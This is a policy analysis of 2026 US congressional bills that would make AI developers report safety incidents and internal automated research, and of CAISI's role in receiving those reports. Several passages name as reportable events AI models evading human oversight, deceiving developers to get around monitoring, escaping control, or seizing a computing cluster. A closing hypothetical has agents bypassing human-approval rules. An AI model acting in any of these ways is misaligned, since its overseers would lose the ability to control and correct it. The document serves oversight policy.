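In June 2026 Representative Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would establish CAISI in statute for the first time, assign it 27 duties, and authorize $100 million a year for three years. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director.

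Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the director within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, a failure of the measures meant to reduce a model's risks, and loss of control of a model. Large developers could also send the director confidential reports on catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The provision allowing these reports sets no schedule for them. State attorneys general could sign up to receive both kinds of report. A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

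The draft would turn CAISI into something close to a regulator. CAISI would license independent verification organizations, the private auditors that check developers' safety practices, and would refer violations to the Attorney General. Its director would also be included in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, so an alarming report could reach the president's security staff without going through the Commerce Secretary.

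The draft's secrecy rules have a gap for incident and risk reports. Its main confidentiality clause exempts information from FOIA, forbids publication without the company's consent, and bars governments at every level from using the information to regulate the company. But that clause covers what companies provide under the subsection listing CAISI's duties, and the reports come under a different section. That section requires the director to limit access to staff who need the information, but otherwise existing law governs the reports. A developer could argue that its reports help CAISI carry out its duties and therefore get the full protection, but relying on that argument would be risky.

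Where the clause does apply, it may protect companies too much, because it makes no exception for emergencies. If a company told CAISI in confidence that its agents had taken over a computing cluster, officials would need another source for the same facts before they could order the company to do anything.

CAISI's section of the law, including the confidentiality clause, would also expire three years after enactment. If the law were enacted on January 1, 2027, CAISI would have until June 30 to set up the reporting channels and would lose its legal basis on January 1, 2030. If a company filed a research plan in December 2029, the clause would protect it for only a few weeks, although the plan could stay valuable to competitors for a year.

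According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Much of the dispute was over preemption, which means overriding state laws. LawAI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

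### Two bills that rely on cooperation

The more modest CAISI bill, which Obernolte also sponsored and the House Science Committee approved in June, would authorize money for the office and set hiring rules. Accounts of the committee's vote mention no reporting duty for developers and no penalty, so CAISI would probably still have to get its information through agreements. If enacted, the bill would at least make it harder for a future Secretary to abolish the office.

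The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, addresses automated AI research more directly than most of the other bills. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, the bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work was completed without human review, and for an explanation of how the company calculated them. Tests before a model's release would also have to measure its ability to do AI research by itself.

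These are the right questions, and CAISI is clearly the intended reader. But the evaluators would request answers under the voluntary testing agreements, and the sponsors describe no deadline, penalty or new secrecy rule. Companies with little to hide would probably answer, but others could decline or leave their agreements. The bill would still be a useful start, because CAISI could learn from the cooperative companies which figures they can produce and how much their definitions differ.

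### Seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a much stricter bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477. It would have the Commerce Secretary write rules identifying which models and developers could pose significant risks. Those developers would have seven days to report certain events to the Secretary, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight, a credible attempt to steal its weights, or new abilities that could help someone build a weapon. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

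Under one trigger, a company would have to report evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI, if the company has reason to believe this could seriously affect national security or public safety. The duty would apply whether or not the company has released the model, so it would cover a model that only the company's own researchers use.

This duty would apply only if the model shows the ability "when unprompted", a condition that could let companies avoid much of it. If "unprompted" means without any instruction from a person, the duty would rarely apply, because engineers usually give research agents a goal and tell them to pursue it. The drafters may have meant only to exclude abilities that appear in a special test designed to draw them out. The Secretary would have 180 days to issue guidelines and could adopt that reading, but it would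 be safer for Congress to delete the words.

The trigger also depends on what a model can do rather than how much of the research it does. A company that had reported that a model could run experiments by itself might not have to report again when the share of experiments run that way rose from a tenth to nine tenths. The Secretary must require further reports as new material information emerges, and this requirement might cover the increase if the guidelines included it.

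The act protects reports more carefully than the June draft does. It would exempt them from FOIA and state disclosure laws, and a company would keep its legal privileges after filing. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that wrote it. Agencies could not use it to regulate or punish that company, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. The same limits would apply if the Secretary shared a report with another agency.

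The safety exception is necessary but very broad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department justified its export order against Anthropic's models on national security grounds, and a similar order based on a company's own report would probably fall within the exception. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that its report would not appear in a lawsuit, but much less confident that it would not lead to a restriction.

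The Secretary could subpoena records and witnesses and impose penalties of up to $2 million a day. If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. This rule would make it harder for officials to suppress a report, though the Secretary would judge whether a risk was serious enough.

The bill does not mention CAISI. The Secretary could have CAISI's staff, BIS, or officials elsewhere in the government read the reports.

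### An Under Secretary for AI Security

Obernolte and Trahan revised their June draft and introduced it on July 23 as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, this official would write the act's rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee the private auditors. The June draft would have given most of these tasks to CAISI's director.

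The heads of NIST and BIS are also under secretaries, so the new official would presumably rank alongside them. The act's rules on reports and audits do not mention CAISI. CAISI would presumably stay in NIST and keep testing models under its agreements, while the most sensitive information about the same companies went to a different office in the department. The Under Secretary could ask CAISI for help but would not be required to.

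Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. The definition of an incident now includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but no longer includes every failure of a safety measure.

Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The June draft had no such schedule. The new rule resembles California's and shares its weakness in letting a company call its risk low without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a weapon, serious crimes that a model commits by itself, or a model that escapes control. None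 of the bills from June and July would require the regular figures on automation that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

The outside auditors might tell the government more than the summaries would. They would have access to the staff and unredacted records of a very large developer, and their work would cover internal use. They would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

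However, the act defines large developers partly by revenue. A developer must submit the quarterly summary only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The thresholds for outside assessments are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A startup that spent $12 billion on research and sold nothing would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't have to submit the summary or undergo the assessments, even if it were automating its research faster than any other developer.

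The act's FOIA exemption covers only material from the independent assessments, so the quarterly summaries and incident reports would also have weaker protection than the auditors' work. For those documents, the new office would have the same problems NIST has now in deciding what counts as confidential commercial information. The exemption itself may be defective. Any new FOIA exemption must cite a specific paragraph of FOIA. The June draft and Moran's bill both cite it, but the FRONTIER Act cites only FOIA as a whole, so a journalist who sued for an auditor's report could argue that the exemption is invalid. Congress could fix this by adding the paragraph number.

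The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final, renewable one up to 90. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. Trahan's office describes these orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Developers might welcome that, since they could demand a hearing and go to court, and the Secretary would have to give written reasons.

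*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls the act "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with more force behind it. Critics on LessWrong have also objected that the act barely creates the office meant to carry it out, and the text largely supports them. The Under Secretary first appears in a one-sentence definition, which leaves the appointment to the Commerce Secretary. The sponsors' summary mentions no budget or staff for the office, while the June draft had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI to do similar work. The act's registration fees may cover only the cost of registration.

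This could soon cause trouble, because the new office would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations and open the reporting channels. The sponsors do not appear to have replied to the objection. They could reasonably answer that Congress often leaves staffing to later spending bills, and that the Secretary can assign existing employees in the meantime. CAISI's employees would be the obvious choice, and CAISI, which has only about 30 people, could lose its best staff.

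The table compares the three summer bills that would make reporting compulsory.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | AI Incident Reporting Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | CAISI's director | Commerce Secretary | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Regular reports on internal use | Channel exists, but no schedule | None | Risk summary, normally every three months |
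| Automated research as a trigger | No | Yes, if the model was "unprompted" | No |
| FOIA exemption | Unclear for incident and risk reports | Yes | Only for auditors' material |
| Limits on use against the company | Unclear for incident and risk reports | Yes, with a broad safety exception | None for incident and risk reports |
| Maximum daily penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |
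| CAISI's role | Receives reports and licenses auditors | None stated | None stated |

### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under discussion by the first week of December, a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the July bill, which would have displaced several state rules, including those under which California already receives summaries of internal risk.

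Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verification organizations to examine the companies. Obernolte had not joined the new version, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Private organizations would evaluate the models, which fits Schiff's (2026) argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. A license tied to release is poorly suited to learning about internal research, because a company that never planned to release its best model might never apply for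 one, unless the monitors' duties also covered internal use.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about automated research. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) announced it in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office listed incident reporting, published safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. The full discussion draft followed on December 2, Targeted News Service reported.

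Under that draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit the computing power and other resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, CAISI would get most of these powers in September 2028, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

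The White House's Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report. If the companies comply, auditors will be examining them before any law establishes which official reads the results.

### Three designs, and why the drafters switched

Two proposals would have CAISI itself receive the information. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would require developers to send it incident reports, and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have it ask for figures on automated research. CAISI could compare this information with its own tests, and developers already know the office. But the June draft would also have CAISI license auditors and refer companies to the Attorney General, so developers might stop treating it as a harmless technical partner.

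Another design gives the reports to a more powerful official and has CAISI help interpret them. Moran's bill allows this but doesn't require it. The Secretary would have the power to issue subpoenas and impose penalties, so CAISI's staff could stay on good terms with the companies. But the staff would have to rely on the Secretary to show them the reports and consider their advice.

The December bills and July's FRONTIER Act would create a new regulator that takes over CAISI's work or absorbs the center. The FRONTIER Act would leave CAISI as it is and send the reports to another recipient. The SAFE AI Act seems to turn CAISI into a regulator or part of one. CAISI would keep its name, but companies would be dealing with an office that could slow their research.

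In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing program in the Energy Department that would leave out the Commerce Department altogether. Developers could not sell an advanced system until it met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill's text, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, would have officials analyze "automated AI development capabilities" in a plan for permanent oversight. The Energy Department has long experience with classified research, but it would have to build the relationships with AI companies that CAISI already has.

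Obernolte and Trahan do not seem to have explained why they took the reports away from CAISI between June and July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, says only that the bill grew out of the broader June framework. The LessWrong post notes that the two members dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and narrowed the preemption of state laws.

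Outside criticism influenced some of the changes. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, who had concerns about the June draft but praised the July bill after what she called substantial engagement and feedback. She praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules, not the new recipient.

The sponsors may have made the switch because the House Science Committee had just approved a separate CAISI bill and they saw no need to establish the office twice. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would be a more natural home for a regulatory bill. The sponsors may also have decided that licensing auditors and enforcing deadlines did not belong in NIST, which is not a regulator. If so, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors reached the opposite conclusion five months later.

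### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with a large role for CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), identifies a mandatory CAISI evaluation before each release as the proposal's centerpiece. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI could finish its evaluations on time. If developers released 30 frontier models in a year and CAISI could evaluate only 20 in time, the other ten would reach the public without a completed evaluation.

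The institute also worries about the term "critical safety incident", which OpenAI's proposal shares with several of the bills. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Disputes over what counts as a serious gain in automated research could easily last as long.

OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI an important recipient of test results, but not necessarily of internal research reports. For internal research, OpenAI has instead asked for a rule requiring companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. Such a rule would make the choice of recipient less important, at least for the figures that companies can safely publish.

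Anthropic's approach depends more on private evaluators. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies periodically. They would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

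Under the draft, Commerce would receive reports only on risks of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that evade their developers' control. A doubling of the pace of research would not be reportable unless an evaluator connected it to one of these risks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

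Both companies' proposals would keep the government focused on products or emergencies. This is understandable, since regular reports on internal research would take up the companies' time and expose their plans. So developers' support for a federal framework is not good evidence that they would support internal research reports.

### CAISI staff inside the companies

The Institute for Progress's proposal to place CAISI staff inside the companies is part of a broader plan. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to be the government's hub for understanding automated AI research, with help from experts in other offices.

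The main advantage of this plan is that people on site notice things nobody would put in a quarterly report. A CAISI researcher who attends planning meetings might hear that staff had stopped reading the agents' experiment summaries, weeks before any figure on human review changed. The researcher would also learn which questions to ask. If the company's written answers later seemed vague, CAISI would know enough to press for details.

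CAISI could serve as a hub without being the legal recipient of every report. Developers could file with the Secretary or a new regulator, and CAISI could combine those filings with its model tests and its staff's observations. This would require a rule that the legal recipient promptly share each report with CAISI, and none of the summer bills contains one.

A company could stop inviting the visitor to important meetings, and CAISI could not require it to let them back in. Someone who spent two years in a friendly office might also start to see problems the way the company's staff do. Rotating staff between companies would reduce this danger, but developers would object to someone who knew their plans moving to a competitor's office. CAISI could instead bring each person back for several months between postings, but that would require more staff than it has now.

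The SAFE AI Act would address the access problem by giving government evaluators a legal right to be on site. It would also change what employees tell them. An engineer might tell a visiting researcher that the agents' work was getting hard to check, but would probably be more careful with an evaluator whose agency could limit the company's research, and might ask a lawyer first.

### One sudden speedup under two designs

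A hypothetical case makes the difference between the designs easier to see. A developer begins using a powerful new model internally in April 2028. By Monday, May 1, its managers know that agents are starting 70 percent of its experiments without approval, up from 20 percent in March, and that research is moving about twice as fast. The agents have followed all their instructions. The managers believe the change could matter for national security, and nobody outside the company knows about it.

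If Congress had passed the Great American AI Act draft in early 2027, CAISI would be the recipient, but the company would not be required to send it anything, because no one has stolen the weights, no safety measure has failed, and the company has not lost control of the model. The company could choose to use the confidential channel for risks from internal models at any time. More likely, CAISI would learn of the change months later, from an auditor or a test of the model.

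The answer would be different if the agents had bypassed a rule requiring human approval for large training runs. This might count as the failure of a safety measure, in which case CAISI would get a report by May 16. Its staff could compare the report with their own tests that week, and its director could warn the National Security Council without asking the Secretary. CAISI could not order the company to stop, though someone in the White House might call the company.

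If the AI Incident Reporting Act were in force, a company that accepted the broad reading of "unprompted" would have to report to the Commerce Secretary by May 8, even though no agent had broken a rule. The Secretary could give the report to CAISI the same day and ask whether the claimed speedup was plausible. CAISI's staff might want the computing logs and a list of what the agents could do without approval, and the Secretary could subpoena both. If the Secretary saw an ongoing risk of serious harm, congressional leaders would have to be told by May 10.

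The company's lawyers might still decide that the agents were "prompted" because an engineer had told the agents to improve the next model, and so send no report. If the Secretary learned the truth on August 6 and disagreed with the lawyers, 90 days of penalties would total at most $180 million, which a company spending billions on research could afford. The Secretary might also receive the report on time but never pass it to CAISI. The officials deciding what to do would then have the legal power to question the company, but perhaps nobody who could tell whether its answers made sense.
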